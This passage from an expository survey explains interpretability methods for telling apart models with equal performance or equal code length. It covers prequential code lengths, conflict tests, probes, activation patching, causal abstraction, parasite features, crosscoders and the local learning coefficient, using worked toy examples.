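In some experiments, code lengths did predict which feature of the input a model would use. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why models often rely on shortcuts even though they can also learn the feature that determines the label. They proposed that which feature a model uses depends on how easily it can learn each one and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

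To measure how easily a model can learn a feature, they labelled examples according to that feature alone and calculated the prequential code length in blocks, as Voita and Titov did. But they trained the whole model instead of a probe on frozen representations, so they were measuring code lengths of fine-tuning. They did this once for the shortcut and once for the real feature. The ratio

code length of the shortcut / code length of the real feature

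is high when the real feature is relatively easy to learn.

The first test of the idea used a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits to learn. When the real feature was whether the sequence contained a 1, which took about 0.3 kilobits, the network learned to ignore the 2 when only one training example in 1,000 contradicted the shortcut. When the real feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, which took 398 kilobits, the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

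They then trained language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of real features and shortcuts. In one pair, the real feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman." The shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular, as "lawyer" is. For each pair, the researchers found the smallest share of contradicting examples with which the model classified nearly everything correctly.

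This share had a correlation of −0.82 with the ratio of code lengths for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the real feature was to learn relative to the shortcut, the fewer contradicting examples a model needed. When the real feature was easier, models tended to use it even if no training example contradicted the shortcut, as when the pothole letters always arrive through the website. Code lengths from two further runs, each with labels that follow only one cue, can help predict which cue a model will use.

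Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that ease of learning causes a model to use a feature. To test this, they suggest first training the model on another task that makes a feature easier to learn, then checking whether the model uses that feature more.

Later work extends the finding to other kinds of training and behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same method to reinforcement learning, using pairs of features with ratios from 0.19 to 5.64. *MultiContrievers* (2024) cites evidence that when a probe can easily learn gender from a model, the model also shows more gender bias in classifying biographies and working out who a pronoun refers to.

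The relationship between how easily a probe learns a feature and whether the model uses it may not hold after training. Lovering and colleagues measured how easily a probe could learn the features before the models learned the task. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that training models to avoid a shortcut can make information about it easier for a probe to learn. A short code after training may therefore only mean that the model represents a feature, whether or not it uses it.

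Marty and colleagues use code lengths to predict how the choice of feature changes with the amount of data. In their theory, a network chooses the predictor with the lowest total cost:

total cost = bits to describe the predictor + n × extra bits per example

The extra bits are the bits the predictor needs beyond the entropy of the labels. Suppose the council's model could sort letters by their arrival route, by their words, or by their words and the sender's name. Sorting by route is quick to learn but often wrong. Names take a long time to learn, but they help because some residents always write about the same thing.

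| What the model uses | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per letter | Total for 500 letters | Total for 5,000 | Total for 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 50 | 0.5 | 300 | 2,550 | 25,050 |
| Words | 500 | 0.1 | 550 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Words and names | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The route requires the least information up to 1,125 letters, the words up to 13,000, and the words and names together after that. More data therefore helps the council at first, because the route comes to require more information than the words. Beyond 13,000 letters, more data leads the model to use names as well, which will mislead it if a resident who has always complained about potholes writes about a tree.

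Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as smaller or greater than five. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable cue, while a small watermark was more predictive but required memorising many patterns. As the training set grew, the networks switched from one feature to another, in line with the theory. The researchers used how a network learns each predictor to estimate how much information is needed to describe it, so the theory uses one set of training runs to predict another. This makes the agreement less surprising, but a developer can still use the first set to spot a shortcut before the main training begins.

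In both studies, the researchers knew the candidate features in advance and measured each one separately. They compared total code lengths, not values of EDL. The losses from one ordinary fine-tuning run provide only a single code length and no list of candidates. The success of these predictions does not show that anyone could infer from that number which feature the model learned.

### Equal performance and equal profiles

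Zhong and colleagues matched networks on accuracy, Kumar and colleagues on the finished pictures, and Shuttleworth and colleagues on accuracy on the new task. None of them matched networks on information profiles, which is a stricter condition because it requires equal EDL at every dataset size. Some of the pairs might have had different profiles, and a researcher who compared those profiles might have noticed that the networks differed. The experiments show that networks can perform equally well and still differ internally, but there is no direct evidence of how often networks with equal profiles also differ internally.

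Modular addition is a poor test of this if researchers measure EDL during the original training. Sager and colleagues put all the training sums into a single batch, so the first loss on every label came from the untrained network. They trained on 60 per cent of the 961 possible sums, or about 577. If the untrained network gives all 31 answers equal probability, the code length is 577 × log₂ 31, or about 2,860 bits, whatever the network later learns. Two networks with the same starting weights and the same final test loss would then have the same EDL, but only because the code length does not reflect how they learned.

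A better test would take trained networks whose mechanisms are already known and fine-tune them on something new. Researchers could fine-tune Clock and Pizza networks on subtraction, or the two skull networks on another picture. If Kumar and colleagues are right that a fractured representation makes learning harder, the fractured network should have the larger EDL, provided both networks reach the same final loss.

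Each comparison would need the same training data in the same order, the same test set, several dataset sizes and a range of learning rates. It would also need many networks of each type, because networks that use the same mechanism can differ in how quickly they learn. Suppose the EDL of Clock networks on 500 subtraction problems ranged from 400 to 600 bits, and that of Pizza networks from 450 to 650. An EDL of 500 bits could come from either mechanism. If the ranges overlapped at every dataset size, researchers could choose a Clock and a Pizza network with matching EDL profiles, then use causal interventions such as activation patching to check whether the two still worked differently after fine-tuning.

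## Methods that can tell mechanisms apart

Two models with the same EDL may follow different cues, encode different information, or use the same information in different ways. Several other methods can distinguish these possibilities, and the simplest requires only the models' answers.

### Which cue does the model follow?

In a conflict test, a researcher lists the mechanisms that could explain a model's success, finds or writes inputs for which those mechanisms would produce different answers, and records what the model does. One letter about a fallen tree, sent through the website, is enough to distinguish model A, which reads only the word, from model B, which reads only the route. Reizinger and colleagues similarly separated models with the same test loss by using prompts that already broke one of two rules.

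A real model may combine cues, so a single percentage can mislead. Suppose the council tests the model on 100 letters about trees that came through the website and 100 about potholes that came by post, and the model follows the word in half of the 200. It may give the two cues equal weight and so assign both departments a probability near 1/2 on every letter. Or it may choose Parks whenever the cues conflict, which means following the word on all the tree letters and the route on all the pothole letters. The council can tell these cases apart by counting how often the model follows the word in each group and looking at the probabilities.

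Conflicting inputs are often unusual, so a model may do badly on them because they are unfamiliar rather than because it relies on the wrong cue. A useful control is a set of letters that are unusual in a way that shouldn't matter, such as letters written entirely in capitals. If the model sorts these correctly, unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for its errors on the conflicting letters.

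Conflict tests cannot separate mechanisms that give the same answer on every input. The Clock and the Pizza can both get every sum right, so a researcher has to compare their output scores instead of their answers. The counting and comparing networks from the introduction also have the same scores and differ only in their internal activity.

### What is encoded?

A probe can show whether a network encodes a property, but high accuracy may only mean that the probe has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by giving words random labels, like the random tags that Voita and Titov used. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels.

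The probe that Voita and Titov trained on ELMo's lowest layer had a selectivity of −2.6 percentage points, so its high accuracy on parts of speech could have come from memorising words. Comparing code lengths can help, and so can using a smaller probe, which can memorise less.

Even a selective probe does not show that a network uses the information it encodes. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine copying an English language model and adding one neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy would behave exactly like the original, even though a probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from the neuron.

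Sutter and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which can add two-digit numbers. They identified a plane in the activity of layer 20 that separates sums that require carrying a one, such as 27 + 64, from sums that don't, such as 18 + 11. Removing the part of the activity in this plane lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random planes left it at 99.12 per cent on average, with a reported spread of 0.13, so the drop may be real, but it is tiny. Nearly half of all two-digit sums involve a carry, and the model would have got many of them wrong if it had depended on this plane. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't need the plane.

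Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. The third suggests another check. If the council's model uses an internal state to represent road repairs, that state should sometimes be active when the model wrongly sends a letter to Roads.

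### What is used?

To find out what a network uses, researchers must change its activity and observe the output. In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, the source, and record the activity at a chosen location. They then run it on another input, the base, replace the activity at that location with the recorded values, and let the network finish.

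Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It might compute a + b and then add c, or it might compute b + c and then add a. The base is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and the source is 4 + 6 + 9 = 19. The output after patching depends on what the patched location contains:

| What the location contains | Output after patching |
|---|---|
| a + b | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| The finished sum | 19 |
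| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

An output of 13 supports the hypothesis that the network adds a and b first. One pair of inputs could give this result by chance, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts.

Causal abstraction makes the idea general. It requires a translation from the network's internal states to the variables of a simpler algorithm, here a, b, c, a + b and the total. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention in a chosen set,

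translation of (the network's states after the intervention) = the algorithm's states after the matching intervention

In the example, replacing a + b with 10 makes the algorithm output 13, and the network must also output 13 when researchers patch the location that corresponds to a + b. Geiger and colleagues propose that this is what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, provided the translation belongs to a suitable class.

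The translation is necessary because a network rarely keeps each variable in its own units. Distributed alignment search instead looks for directions in a layer's activity, using gradient descent to rotate the layer's coordinates until swapping a few of the new ones has the effect that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers could not match groups of individual units to an algorithm that compares the objects in each pair separately, but they found a match after rotating the coordinates.

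Searching for a translation can also make a false hypothesis look true, as with Sutter and colleagues' plane for carrying. They hypothesized that the model adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and has a separate variable for the carry. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had not produced this effect reliably, but the swaps worked well when the translation could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. The model could do without this same plane, so the successful swaps do not show that the plane is the model's carry variable.

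For example, suppose one of Model A's units, s, records the word (+1 for "pothole", −1 for "tree") and determines the department. Another unit, r, records the route (+1 for the website, −1 for post) but has no effect on the output. Someone who suspects that the route determines the department can patch r, see no effect, and correctly reject the idea.

Suppose the researcher describes the same activity with two new coordinates, z₁ = r and z₂ = s − r. Since s = z₁ + z₂, changing z₁ while keeping z₂ fixed changes both r and s. A pothole letter sent through the website has r = s = 1, so z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. If we swap in z₁ = −1 from a letter that came by post, both r and s become −1 and the model chooses Parks, as the false hypothesis predicts. On letters whose cues agree, every swap gives the predicted department, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent, although the model never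 uses the route.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature because its information comes from one direction and its influence on the output comes from another. They prove that a linear translation can create one whenever some direction separates two sufficiently compact groups of inputs and another direction controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can also create one. As a demonstration, they made a language model appear to choose between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject was a man or a woman, which a competent model of English would not do.

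They also found a way to recognise such features by moving the model's activity to many points in the plane and recording how the output changed. For a real feature, the subject's grammatical number, singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs. For the carry, sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed only along the other. A sum's normal position in the plane therefore did not determine its answer.

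Interventions can also mislead by putting the network in a state that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures, which have no effect on later layers, from pernicious ones, which produce the expected output through a pathway that the network never normally uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason, so a method for detecting pernicious cases is hard to validate. Checking for unusual states would not expose the false result for model A, because after the swap, r and s have exactly the values they have for an ordinary tree letter.

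### What did fine-tuning change?

Researchers with access to both the base and tuned models can compare them directly, without first guessing a mechanism. The simplest way is to run both models on the same text and subtract the base model's activations from the tuned model's at the same layer and token. Averaging these differences over many texts gives a direction. If adding this direction to the base model's activations makes that model behave like the tuned one, the direction captures at least part of what changed.

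The average can be uninformative. If the council trained its model to begin every answer with "Please forward this letter to", the largest difference may come from that wording. Comparing letters for different departments helps, because a change that affects every letter equally cannot explain how the model chooses between departments.

Crosscoders look for changes feature by feature. They extend sparse dictionaries, which describe a network's activity as a sum of a few patterns chosen from a long list. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains the standard procedure for a base model and a tuned one:

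1. An encoder for each model gives every feature in a shared list a score, based on that model's activity.
2. The crosscoder averages the two models' scores and keeps only the highest.
3. It rebuilds each model's activity from the remaining features, using a separate version of each feature's pattern for each model.

Training adjusts the encoders and patterns until the rebuilt activity is close to the original. The sizes of a feature's two patterns then indicate where it belongs:

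R = size in the base model/(size in the base model + size in the tuned model)

A value near 1 means the feature belongs to the base model, a value near 0.5 means the two models share it, and a value near 0 means it belongs to the tuned model.

The method also works for models with different designs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion weights, using 100 million pairs of activity patterns from their middle layers. The input text was half web pages and half chatbot conversations. When a feature seemed relevant to a difference in behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened it and observed the effect. This check is necessary because a crosscoder, like a probe, can find features in the activity that the network does not use.

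R can also misclassify features. If fine-tuning only doubles a feature's strength, its sizes in the two models might be 1 and 2, which gives R = 0.33 and makes the feature look partly new. The crosscoder may also drop a feature that really is new. Suppose the new feature scores 0 in the base model and 4 in the tuned one, while a shared feature scores 3 in both. The averages are 2 and 3, so if only one feature can stay, the crosscoder drops the new one. Training can correct this by raising the new feature's score, but the correction is weak if the feature is rarely active in the training text. A crosscoder trained on general text could easily miss what a model learned from a few hundred letters to the council.

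Comparing each of two tuned models with its base shows where it has changed. If the changes differ, the mechanisms may still be the same, because networks can implement one mechanism with different weights and activity. But the comparison can suggest where to intervene, especially when fine-tuning has left an old capability largely intact, as in Jain and colleagues' network, which kept counting *a* and added one to the count.

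### How complex is the solution?

A network that has memorised its training data and one that has found a general rule may have the same training loss, but the one with the rule may depend on fewer details of its weights. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. It comes from singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which many different weight settings can give the same predictions.

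The weight settings near the trained one whose loss is at most ε higher form a region. As ε gets smaller, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. If the loss rises with the square of a single weight, the region is an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If it rises with the squares of two weights, the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the second weight doesn't affect the loss, λ stays at 1/2, because redundant weights don't add to the LLC.

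Picking out a smaller region takes more bits, about λ log₂(1/ε), which connects λ to description length. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use this connection to improve on the two-part codes that once seemed hopeless for neural networks. The sender specifies the weights only as precisely as the data justify, rather than using 32 bits for each one. Under some simplifying assumptions, the resulting code for n examples exceeds the shortest possible code by about λ log n, however many weights the network has.

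Nobody can measure these volumes directly for a large model. Researchers instead sample weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and see how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights)

Here β controls how strongly the sampling favours low losses. In the one-weight example with loss w², the average rise is 1/(2nβ), so the formula correctly gives 1/2. For large networks, the sampling is only approximate, and an extra term keeps the samples close to the trained weights.

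Urdshals and colleagues tested the estimate on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to at most 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98), meaning that models with a higher LLC were harder to compress.

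This check is useful, but it confirms less than the figure suggests. The fits leave out some stages of training, and both quantities grew during training, so we should expect them to rise together anyway. The theory predicts a linear relationship with the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values a weight can take, but the results section describes a linear relationship with the number of values itself. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings and probably differ from the true LLC.

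Unlike EDL, the LLC is a property of the finished weights, not of the training run. The two linear models that reached the same weights at different learning rates have different EDLs but the same LLC. The LLC could therefore show that one of two models with equal EDL has a more complex solution, but not what that solution is. On letters whose cues agree, Models A and B have the same loss for any given weight, so an LLC estimate based on those letters would be the same for both.

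### How much interventions can settle

Of these methods, only interventions directly test how a network produces its answers, so it matters whether they lead to a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to examine completely. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned the same task as the counting and comparing networks, telling whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1.

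In one study, researchers looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that can do the task with the rest removed. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right. The units of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where interchange interventions matched either one perfectly. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

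The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

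A circuit that can do a task by itself may still not explain how the full network does it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A gives every correct answer, and so does one with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them because they are the same size, and both explanations are wrong because the network uses both units. Suppose the input is 0 and we set A to 1. The network's output changes to 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters. Testing more interventions can therefore rule out explanations that fewer would allow.

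The example also shows why removing a part can mislead. Deleting A doesn't change the answers, because B still works, so someone might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use A. The same mistake could happen with Llama's plane for carrying if the model also stores the carry elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found that structurally different circuits carried out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested the circuits in its own experiments and found they were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tried every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident.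 Questions that a model answers confidently are therefore a better place to look for its mechanism.

The size of a circuit's components also affects how similar two circuits look. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components, such as whole layers, vary little between examples of the same task, but circuits for different tasks also share most of these components. Circuits made of single neurons are more specific to a task but vary more between examples. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. Anyone claiming that two networks share a mechanism therefore has to specify which details they are ignoring.

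The freedom to choose a translation is a more fundamental difficulty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible translation is allowed, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that each layer retains enough information to identify the input and that some state of the layer can produce each possible output. An unrestricted translation can then work like a lookup table, identifying the inputs from the layer's activity and choosing a state that gives the output the algorithm predicts.

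In practice, interchange intervention accuracy can be high even when the network can't solve the task. In one experiment, language models read sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and had to continue with "Juana". The algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible enough translation, accuracy reached 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task, because the translation itself had learned to do it.

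One reply is to allow only simple translations. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, linear translations reached near-perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their success roughly tracked the model's own. This supports the restriction, but parasite features show that linear translations can also mislead.

A better reply is to test whether a translation generalises. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guides to which translations to allow in an explanation. Hewitt and Liang's controls can also help, because if a search finds a variable for an arbitrary feature as easily as for the proposed one, finding the proposed one is weak evidence for it.

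Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control what the network does. This standard works well for comparing two models. If a hypothesis passes a demanding set of tests in one model and fails them in the other, the models differ in that respect, even if each has several acceptable explanations.

### A protocol for two models with equal EDL

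Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two pretrained models on the same 500 two-digit sums, in the same order, and their EDL values differ by at most about 10 bits. This is roughly the uncertainty from a test set of 2,500 sums if individual losses have a standard deviation of 1 bit. Suppose also that, by chance, the ones digits in every training and test sum add up to 10 or more exactly when the first number ends in 5 or more. Three quarters of all two-digit sums fit this pattern, including 27 + 64 and 32 + 15.

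The researcher begins by writing down the rival mechanisms:

- **Carry rule:** The model uses both ones digits to decide whether to carry, then adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits.
- **Shortcut:** The model carries whenever the first number ends in 5 or more.
- **Rough estimate:** The model estimates the total to within a few units and works out its last digit exactly. It then chooses the number nearest to the estimate that ends in that digit.

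All three mechanisms can give the right answer to every training and test sum, so researchers may not be able to tell from a model's loss which one it uses. They need cases where the mechanisms would give different results. Behavioural tests use sums that break the regularity. Interventions replace the quantity a mechanism depends on, either the decision to carry or the rough estimate, with its value from another sum. The table uses values from 18 + 11 and assumes an estimate of 29.

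| Test | Carry rule | Shortcut | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to 18 + 11 | 29 | 39 | 29 |
| Answer to 24 + 68 | 92 | 82 | 92 |
| 27 + 64 after the swap | 81 | 91 | 31 |
| 32 + 15 after the swap | 47 | 57 | 27 |

The behavioural test comes first because it is easy to run. The regularity fails for 2,025 two-digit sums. Answers that are 10 too high on sums like 18 + 11 and 10 too low on sums like 24 + 68 would favour the shortcut. Correct answers to nearly all 2,025 sums would rule out the shortcut but leave the other two mechanisms possible.

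The researcher then searches each model for activity that produces the effects in the table when swapped, allowing only simple translations and using sums that the model answers confidently. The final test uses numbers not used in the search. An answer of 81 to the first swap favours the carry rule, and 31 favours the rough estimate. Each pair of predictions also differs from 91 and 47, the answers the model would give if the swaps had no effect.

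Since Llama's parasite feature also produced answers like 81, the researcher has to check whether the model's answers depend on the activity being tested. One way is to set the supposed carry variable to "no carry" for every sum. If the model uses the carry rule, its answers should become 10 too low on sums with a carry and stay correct on the others. If the model uses a rough estimate, replacing the estimate with its average should make most answers wrong but leave their last digits right. If accuracy barely changes, the activity may be a parasite feature or one of several copies, and the researcher should change all the likely copies together. As a control, the same search should fail for an arbitrary variable, such as whether both tens digits are odd, and on a copy of the model with random weights.

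Running the tests on the two models before fine-tuning would show whether either mechanism was already in place. A carry variable that passed every test in the base model would be much better evidence of elicitation than a low EDL.

One run of each model is not enough, because the mechanism may depend on the random seed. Suppose the researcher fine-tunes each model ten times, changing the seed and the order of the sums, and EDL remains about equal. If the first model uses the carry rule in nine runs and the second in only one, the starting models almost certainly matter. If they didn't, ten carry-rule runs among the twenty would be split at least this unevenly only about once in 900 times. If each model uses the carry rule in about half its runs, the mechanism depends mainly on chance. If all twenty runs pass the tests for the carry rule, the models share a mechanism at this level of detail,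 though they may still differ in how they detect the carry. If a model fails the tests for all three mechanisms, the researcher needs a new hypothesis and new sums to test it.
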